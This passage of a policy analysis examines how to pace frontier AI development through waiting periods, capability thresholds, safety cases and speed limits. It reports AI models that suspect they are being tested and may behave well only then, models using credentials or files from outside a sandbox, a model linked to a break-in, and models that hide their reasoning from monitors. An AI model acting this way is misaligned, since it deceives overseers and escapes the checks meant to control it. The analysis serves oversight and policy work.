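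annawang's design doesn't count further training of a checkpoint as internal use. That could leave a gap if the training tasks are real research problems, because the company might save the model's best solutions and apply them elsewhere. An auditor would need to treat any use of those solutions outside the training run as a use of the model.

Small upgrades can weaken a rule that covers only "significantly greater" capabilities. Suppose a gain of 5 points on a capability index counts as significant. The company that gains 10 points a quarter could then avoid the wait entirely by upgrading its model 2 points at a time, if each version is compared only with the last. Comparing each version with the newest model that has completed a wait is better, but the company could still use models nearly 5 points more capable than that one without waiting. It gains about 6.7 points in 60 days, so its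 researchers would be using AI less than 2 points behind the frontier, as if the 60-day wait were only about 15 days.

annawang's answer is to cover whole families of models. Once any checkpoint in a family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, every checkpoint in that family has to wait, including the weaker ones. The company would face a penalty if it wrongly claimed that a family wasn't covered. But people could still disagree about what belongs to a family, and about which abilities matter. A new model might score about the same as the old one on general tests and be much better at designing training runs. For a rule about AI research, that second ability is the important one, and the company has every reason to measure it badly.

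A company could also use someone else's new model. If Company A releases a model 30 days after training, Company B could start using it for research at once, while A has to wait another month or more. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover research with any new model, including those made by other companies. elifland and romeo consider "uniform" waits that delay outside use as well, which would also prevent this but would make the public wait for the model.

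A company could use distillation to get around a rule based on age. It could train a nine-month-old model on the answers of a new one, so the regulator would have to treat the result as new. elifland and romeo mention an alternative rule that would let researchers use any model no more capable than those the company had some months ago. A company could then use a new model that is cheaper but no smarter, but the regulator would have to test capabilities instead of checking dates.

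### What piles up during the wait

During a wait, a company can keep training models and looking for better algorithms, so it builds up stronger models that staff may not yet use for research. If a regulator suddenly ended a nine-month wait in the six-month example, research speed would jump by about 80% as staff switched to the newest model. Ending a 60-day wait would raise it by about 20%. Both jumps are smaller than the doubling caused by lifting the 15% cap on research compute in the previous section's example.

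annawang considered a stricter version in which the company could not train the next checkpoint until the current one had completed its wait, and rejected it for two reasons. Better algorithms would accumulate while training stood still, as they do during Anthropic's pretraining delay. Developers would also submit fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would hold up their work.

### Checking that a company waited

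The filing date is extremely reliable evidence, because if the auditor receives a hash on 3 March, the company can't later claim to have filed that checkpoint in January. But a list of hashes doesn't show whether staff are using a checkpoint before its date or using one that the company never filed. To find out, auditors need the compute records that Lifland considers necessary for nearly every pacing rule. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would also help, as their supplement on waiting periods explains.

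Reports would also have to arrive quickly. With a 14-day wait, the first of Dean and Larsen's two-weekly reports might not appear until the wait was ending, so an auditor would need direct access to the logs. Four reports could appear during a 60-day wait.

Under Amodei's proposal and the nine-month rule, the hardest task for auditors is to decide from a model's activity whether it is being used for AI research. Lifland and colleagues think this is doable with some iteration, but exemptions make it harder. Suppose a new model looks for security flaws in the software that runs Anthropic's training clusters, and also makes that software faster. Anthropic could call this security work, which would be partly true.

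Banning all internal use except safety testing would make cheating easier to spot, because almost any other activity in the logs would be a breach. But it would also block more useful work, such as fixing security flaws. Anthropic's models found many of the 18,000 security issues that the company fixed, and a company may badly want its best model for such work. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade.

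### What the extra time is for

A wait before research use gives testers time with a model before it can influence its successor. If the model is deceptive, this time is valuable even if the wait hardly slows progress, because a model that helps train the next one could pass on its goals or hide its faults. Fourteen days is short for this purpose, since it contains only 10 business days, half of what the EU's code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. annawang expects testing to need more time as models improve, since some problems appear only when many copies work together, a task takes a long time, or a model builds up memories. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow two or three rounds of testing at the EU code's length.

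The wait does less to reduce other dangers. Customers may use the model in the meantime, which adds to state hazard, and thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Only a delay to the start of training postpones the risk of theft. This is a reason to value Anthropic's pretraining delay more highly than Lifland's estimate of two or three days suggests. The estimate measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but the company said it delayed training to improve security and alignment first.

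The proposed waits are too short to gain the extra year or two before critical capabilities that Amodei set as a goal in September. Gould and Bostock propose 126 days, about a third of a year. Lifland welcomes a wait of 60 to 90 days as a first step, but would make it longer. In the six-month example, a nine-month wait would add about 19 months to a milestone that was two years away. But Lifland and colleagues estimate that America leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether. A wait long enough to add a year or two could therefore use up the whole lead unless China adopted a similar rule.

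## Capability thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a company must have specified safeguards in place before continuing. It sets no date or speed limit, so the company may go as fast as it likes until a test shows the dangerous ability, and then must wait until the safeguards are ready.

Take the hypothetical company whose best model scores 40 on a capability index and gains 10 points a quarter, and suppose that the threshold is at 60. The company gets there after two quarters. If it can build the safeguards in one quarter, the threshold causes no delay. If it needs five quarters, it waits for three. The delay is

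max(0, s − c),

where s is the time until the safeguards are ready and c is the time until the model reaches the threshold. Safety work therefore sets the pace, much as in Amodei's idea of taking adequate time.

A threshold's effect depends largely on what the company has to stop while it waits. If the threshold blocks only release, the company can keep training, and it could have a model that scores 90 by the time customers get the one that scored 60. Blocking further training as well would keep the company at 60.

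To end the wait, the company needs a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

The easiest argument in a safety case is that the model isn't capable of the harm. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), early safety cases about sabotage by AI models may rely heavily on this argument. As models improve, a developer would need other evidence, for example that staff restrict and monitor the models, and that the models have no tendency to deceive people.

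### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, says the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Other companies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

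Anthropic has since changed its promise several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Keeps the promise, but replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from each threshold |
| March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests by the time it builds models at the current level |
| February 2026 | Makes its promises to delay depend on what rivals do |
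| April 2026 | Adds that it may also pause in other circumstances |

The February rewrite rests on the argument that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following the recommendations if its rivals don't.

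Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models, which could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or whose help has roughly doubled the rate of AI progress. It will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safety measures when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk.

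Neither promise applies if one reckless rival is close behind. Amodei has said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this could easily be the usual situation.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that the company could always revise its policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic even warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

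Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may keep using the model in the meantime.

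### OpenAI, Astra and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, which it set out in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

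*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out two gaps in the 2025 version. OpenAI hadn't specified how it would respond to the Critical level, and a High rating for AI self-improvement led only to tighter security. A model could therefore greatly speed up OpenAI's research without the framework requiring any delay.

Capability thresholds had their first real trial with a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Astra being at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

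OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and that its largest planned run was on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed.

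So a developer did stop work in progress because of a threshold, and gave something up to do so. But customers had the model 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI itself had defined the threshold, judged when Astra reached it and decided when the safeguards were good enough. The pauses were also a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model.

That break-in exposed a weakness in tying safeguards to estimated ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company wasn't monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the inference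 compute it covers.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Every such run would have to pass a check, whether or not the model had reached a capability threshold. OpenAI says it aspires to make this documentation a full safety case.

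Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. If a model reaches one, the company can release it only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research. It warns that its framework can protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

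These frameworks can classify the same model very differently. OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind asks whether the model adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It put off defining one in earlier versions of its policy and dropped the category in February 2026, so hacking ability like Astra's would not by itself have triggered anything under the policy.

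### The case for acting only on danger

A cap on research compute slows a company by the same amount whether its next model is harmless or could help someone build a biological weapon. It can also slow safety work that happens to make models more capable. A capability threshold restricts a company only once a model has dangerous capabilities. If models turn out to be safe, the threshold adds little burden beyond the testing.

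A capability threshold also gives companies a reason to invest in safety, because better safeguards let them proceed sooner. Under a compute cap, a company that builds excellent safeguards goes no faster than one that builds none.

Some people who favour acting on risk want the government to decide what a company may do internally as well as what it may release. Amodei's November proposals would let the government block releases and internal training or use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Rules that cover only release let a company use a dangerous model internally to build the next one. Under these proposals, the government could stop that while leaving the rest of the company's research alone.

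Lifland supports giving the government this power. He expects it to involve contested judgement calls, given the current state of risk assessment, but thinks it is still better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. However, he disagrees with Amodei about relying on this power and sees more promise in caps on research compute.

### Westover's objections

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes the fullest case against this approach. The rule he criticizes would require a company to halt development until it convinces outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control.

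Westover argues that even if a company had a perfect way to tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, it would be a mistake to rely only on blocking dangerous deployments. One reason is that the company may wait until danger is imminent before slowing down, then find that it can't slow down as quickly as it expected.

The earlier example shows roughly how much margin is needed. Suppose the hypothetical company must never have a model above 80. It tests once a quarter and needs a month to stop after a bad result. At 10 points a quarter, it can gain about 13 points between its last good test and the stop, so the threshold has to be no higher than 66. If AI help doubles its speed, it can gain nearly 27 points, so the threshold has to be no higher than 53, and a threshold of 60 would no longer be safe.

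Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold margin. The company replaced it with more general requirements in 2024 because the science of testing wasn't advanced enough to justify a precise figure. It is therefore fair to criticize current practice for slowing development too late, though a regulator could reduce the problem by setting thresholds low and testing often. To decide how low to set them, the regulator would need a rough forecast of how fast AI will progress.

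The magic box also leaves out theft. Someone could steal a company's algorithms and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company never built one. Westover accepts that it might be better to continue until AI models can help secure the company's systems, and pause then. But a rule based only on dangerous deployments gives no reason to pause for security.

This objection is weaker against Amodei's version, which would require a company to assess security risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Anthropic's recommendations also cover theft of a model's weights. Theft of algorithms is harder to deal with, because it could happen at a company whose models have not yet reached any threshold.

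Westover also thinks that a promise to stop later does little for international coordination. Other countries have more reason to believe a company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing down now. And if the pause comes without warning when a model fails a test, there may be too little time to negotiate.

Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He thinks auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, which would leave companies as reckless as before but with official approval.

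Yet Westover also worries that the same kind of rule could hold companies back for too long and let an adversary get ahead. Either outcome is possible, depending on who has the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. A company that has to prove safety could wait for years if nobody knows how to do it, while almost everything will pass if the auditor has to prove danger. A law that required a "strong argument" without assigning the burden of proof would leave the most important decision to whoever was under the most pressure.

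Vague standards also invite favouritism, since a regulator could treat two companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. One answer is a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm:

expected harm = N × P × h.

The expected harm from attacks each year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm added by AI is the difference between this total with and without AI, multiplied by a factor for how the company releases the model. This factor is 1 for ordinary public access.

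Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. This added harm is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how the model is released. If access is limited to trusted customers and the factor is 0.25, the model adds $100 million. If anyone can download it and the factor is 3, it adds $1.2 billion. A regulator that limits added harm to $1 billion a year would block only the downloadable release.

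These figures are invented, and the real ones are not much better supported. Anterola and colleagues call their cyber parameters illustrative, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any number. The method does make it easier to see where people disagree. An auditor who rejected a company's figure for P would have to give a reason, and other companies could ask for the same treatment.

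For now, Westover would slow AI without judging each model's safety. His suggestions include barring models from AI research until they are six months old, or limiting research compute to a tenth of total compute at the end of 2026, or even to zero. Meanwhile, researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment. He thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and recent security failures are enough evidence that full speed is unsafe. This only partly answers the complaint about slowing safe work. His rules would still delay safe projects, but he thinks nobody can yet reliably tell which projects are safe.

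### What METR found in Anthropic's safety case

In October 2026 METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

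A safety argument based on a model's limited ability stops holding as models improve. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. On this evidence, Anthropic doesn't yet have the safety case it would need for a substantially stronger model. A ceiling on monthly risk would depend on the same methods.

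The review also shows that reviewers' conclusions can depend on what evidence they are allowed to see. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### A model that suspects a test

A threshold works only if tests reveal what a model can do and how it will behave. A model that recognised tests could hide an ability or behave well only during the test. Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of models that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

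The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in those 96% of cases.

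For example, suppose a model misbehaves half the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96 of 100 test scenarios, testers should expect about two incidents. How often it misbehaves in real use depends on how often it is suspicious there.

| Suspicion in real use | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 25% |
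| 10% | 2% | 45% |

The danger therefore arises when a model suspects a test more often during tests than in real use. A model that always suspected a test would behave well nearly all the time. A high rate of suspicion in tests is alarming only if the model can also recognize real use, which the 96% figure alone doesn't establish.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Better training may well explain most of this improvement, but some of it could come from better recognition of tests, because Mythos 5.2 also said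 it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did.

Researchers can compare a model's behaviour in scenarios where it voices suspicion that it is being tested with its behaviour in scenarios where it doesn't. This works less well if the model doesn't write its suspicions down. The UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked. The scenarios that arouse no suspicion may also be ones where the model has little reason to misbehave.

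Tests that look more like real work would help, as would records of the model's actual work. But a company can collect those records only by using the model, which the threshold is supposed to delay. The company could partly solve this by letting a few copies do real work with narrow permissions and close monitoring, then widening their use if the records look good. This gives up some protection to get better evidence.

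Pachocki has said that companies may need to slow down as monitoring becomes less reliable, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*. OpenAI has since proposed a series of thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards, the first of which would concern how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). That seems a sensible place to start, since most other evidence about a model becomes less trustworthy if people can't monitor it. OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold would be or how a company would pass it.

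### Whether thresholds can carry a pacing rule

Measurability is currently the weakest of the three premises. Outsiders can count operations before a training run starts, but they can test a model only once it exists, and Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private tests. Access is improving. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. If assessors like these can run their own tests and publish unwelcome results, regulators will be much better informed.

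A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it said the threshold had proven hard to define in practice. The revisions may be honest, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient. Companies also have an incentive not to look for dangerous behavior in their models. Westover expects pacing by safety case to discourage them from testing models on tasks where the models might do something bad, such as hacking. Thresholds set in law, with compulsory tests by outsiders, would reduce both problems.

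Capability thresholds are more relevant to safety than limits on inputs or dates. A threshold that blocks internal use and further training can limit both state hazard and step hazard until protection is ready, provided the model can be contained during the wait. But unlike a limit on compute, thresholds protect only against dangers that someone has thought to list and test for.

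## Limits on how fast measured capability may rise

A capability speed limit caps how much capability a company may gain in a given time. It never brings the company to a stop, as a capability threshold can. The half-speed rule in the first example is a speed limit of 5 points a quarter.

A speed limit on capability gains is the most literal way to pace AI progress. In September Amodei called for "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement" so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Parekh also calls Amodei's later proposal for a waiting period a "speed limit", but that rule sets a number of days and doesn't limit the size of each gain.

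A regulator could set one ceiling for the whole industry that rises by 5 points a quarter, or it could let each company improve on its own last model by up to 5 points a quarter. Suppose the leader scores 40 and a rival scores 30. Under the common ceiling, the rival may catch up as quickly as it can. Under the individual limit, it stays at least 10 points behind for as long as the leader uses its full allowance. The individual limit would therefore favor the leader, which would raise suspicions of regulatory capture.

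Either version needs a unit of measurement. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one person who preferred a speed limit to a pause but had "no idea" how to measure the speed.

### Index points and task hours

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

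The index assumes that a model with capability C, on a benchmark of difficulty D, will score about

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is the benchmark's steepness, or how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits the capabilities and difficulties together, using all the scores it has. The next table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks of difficulty 150.

| Model's capability | Score if a = 0.1 | Score if a = 0.3 |
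|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 73% | 95% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.8% |

The steep benchmark is useful only for models close to its difficulty. Epoch AI notes that such benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that models reach the top score and the benchmarks can't measure further gains.

The formula uses only differences in capability, so Epoch AI has to fix two points on the scale. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium reasoning) at 150. Those models came out almost 14 months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025, so measured capability rose by about 18 points a year between them.

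The other main candidate is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays METR's figures as of October 2026, reports that the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which is roughly sevenfold growth a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 104 to 158 days, so yearly growth could be from 5-fold to 11-fold. A rule that halved the present exponential rate would let the horizon grow 2.7-fold a year on the central estimate, and between 2.2-fold and 3.4-fold across the interval.

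A regulator could also require a success rate above 50%, which shortens the horizon a lot. In Metavert's example, the 50% horizon is probably 16 hours or more, while the 80% horizon is 3 to 4 hours. But the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice of success rate hardly affects a limit on how fast the horizon may grow.

The choice of tasks may matter more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its set of tasks. Progress looked 26% faster on the larger set, though both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could be noise. METR has also revised its estimates for single models. It first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and now lists it at about 12, after correcting a statistical mistake. At the current trend, that revision equals five weeks of progress.

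The regulator must also decide whether to measure growth of the horizon in hours or doublings. Going from 16 hours to 32 is 16 times as much progress as going from 1 hour to 2 if it counts hours, but the same amount if it counts doublings. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon because this makes the trend roughly straight, which amounts to counting doublings. That is a good statistical reason, but it doesn't show that each doubling adds the same amount of danger.

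### Two tests in 2026

Two well-known tests show how much the measured speed of progress can depend on the scale used. The first, ARC-AGI-3, measures reasoning in unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

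The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

The best score rose by about 29 percentage points a quarter on ARC-AGI-3 and 9 on the Remote Labor Index. A limit of 10 points a quarter would have required a drastic slowdown if the regulator used ARC-AGI-3, but would have had no effect if it used the Remote Labor Index. Even after allowing for the S-shaped curve in the ECI formula, progress on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly three times as fast.

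Both tests are right, because models improved faster at one kind of task than at the other. A single speed for AI has to average over such differences. Epoch AI's index does so across many benchmarks, which makes it steadier than any one of them. But *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls a single axis for people and AI models "arguably quite objectionable", because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models. It fits four separate skills instead. A regulator could likewise set four speed limits, but it would then have to decide what to do about a company that exceeded only one.

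### From company wording to a slope

A limit can be set relative to past progress, as Anterola and colleagues do for automated AI research, which avoids choosing an absolute number. The three largest companies' safety frameworks already mention faster progress, but in different words. In April 2026 Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by automation. OpenAI's was a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind wrote of progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

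Anterola and colleagues reconcile the first two by showing that both yield 12 extra months of progress: twice the normal pace for a year fits 24 months of progress into 12, and five times the normal pace for three months fits 15 months into 3. They adopt the second version, which takes more advanced AI to reach, as a minimum that all three companies should be able to accept, including Google DeepMind, whose wording is vague enough to fit.

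Let C be a model's score on the ECI and t its release date. For a company's new model n and an earlier one, n − k, the rate of improvement is

r = (C_n − C_(n−k)) / (t_n − t_(n−k)).

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline rate and the two models came out at least three months apart. The baseline comes from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the baseline were updated with recent data, a steady acceleration would keep raising it, and the test might never detect the acceleration.

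Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the rate was about 44 points a year. Their baseline was the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or about 16 points a year. The newer rate is 2.7 times the baseline, well short of 5.

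The scores come from a published document and are somewhat imprecise. If each score could be off by one point, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4. That range is precise enough to show that Mythos was below five times the baseline, but not to enforce a limit of 2.5 times.

The test triggers a warning but imposes no limit. If it were used as a limit, it would be very loose, since a company could gain about 20 points in three months before reaching it. That might suit some supporters of pacing. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, and says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signers he knows agree. Such a limit would have no effect until AI research accelerated sharply.

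Anterola and colleagues caution that the score depends on which benchmarks go into the index, on the software around the model, and on how much inference compute the testers allow. Past work found the slope fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. The setup can matter more: GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70% with the standard one. If newer models make better use of extra compute, a test with a small compute budget will understate recent progress.

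The index also doesn't show whether gains came from AI systems doing research or from more chips. The difference matters for detecting automated research, and Anterola and colleagues suggest looking at benchmarks of AI research and at each company's compute. It matters much less for a speed limit, because if hackers' tools improve faster than defenders can respond, the cause makes little difference to the defenders.

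The most serious weakness for a pacing rule is that the formula should use the day when the company's staff got the model, but outsiders often know only the release date. Under a limit of 30 points a year, Anthropic could have kept Mythos's 16-point gain within the limit by announcing the model 61 days later. Its researchers could have used the model in the meantime, so a limit based on release dates does little more than delay releases.

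### The SAFE AI Act

In the US, the draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would let a government agency limit the growth of AI capability. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the Act in November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

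*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes what it calls the first bill to deal directly with pacing. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could make companies set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

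The quoted power doesn't specify a unit, and the words "or on inputs" would let CAISI limit compute instead if no measure of capability proved good enough. The draft would also place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use. The evaluators would know when staff got a model and how capable it was, which would largely solve the problem of dates.

The bill's timing is a bigger problem. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, it will grow about 19-fold in that time.

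### Speed limits that change with the evidence

The best theoretical argument for a speed limit is that slow progress keeps open the choice to stop. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) develops this argument in an economic model. Restraint today has option value because people may learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous to develop further.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that any model above 60 on the capability index would cause a disaster. A company that jumps from 50 to 70 finds out too late. Now suppose a speed limit makes the company spend three months at 60 first. If researchers would notice a real danger in that time 80% of the time, and the company would then stop, the chance of disaster falls to 10%. If nobody would stop whatever the researchers found, it stays at 50%.

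A regulator may not know how a company learns about the danger of its own technology, or how much risk the company is willing to take. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that *adaptive* speed limits, which change as people learn more, are robust to both unknowns. They also prove that these are the only robust rules that are time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would still want to follow them when the time came. A related paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that a fixed tax on risky research works in the worst case only alongside a hard quota on experiments. Without a quota, there is no limit to how bad the worst case can be, because an optimistic company can pay the tax and continue.

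These results favour a firm limit over a charge for going fast, but they don't help in choosing the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should decide it and how to monitor and enforce it. They don't insist that AI needs a limit now. In June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, they judged the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

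### A jump nobody planned

Companies can't choose exactly how much a training run will raise measured capability. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5.2, released in November, scored nearly twice as much. A company limited to 5 points a quarter could train for a quarter, expecting to gain 5 points, and gain 15.

The regulator could order the company to lock the model away until its allowance catches up. A model that gains g points under a limit of L points a quarter becomes legal g/L quarters after the previous one, so this company would have to wait two more quarters. The speed limit thus becomes a waiting period that grows with the size of the jump, which fixes a weakness of ordinary waiting periods. But because the model already exists, thieves could steal it, and the company has already taken whatever risk came with training it. Testing checkpoints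 during training would help, because the company could stop as soon as one reached the ceiling.

A jump may also be too narrow to raise the overall score much. If one of 41 tests rose from 10% to 90% and the others stayed the same, their simple average would rise by only about 2 points. The ECI isn't a simple average, but it too can dilute a sudden gain in one skill. If that skill is hacking or designing training runs, the company could stay within the limit while the danger rose sharply.

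A yearly limit is much easier to enforce fairly than a quarterly one because measurement error is smaller relative to the allowance, but it would let a company use its whole allowance in one jump. Suppose each index score has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is more than half of a 5-point quarterly allowance but only 14% of a 20-point yearly one.

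### Low scores on purpose, and tests without room at the top

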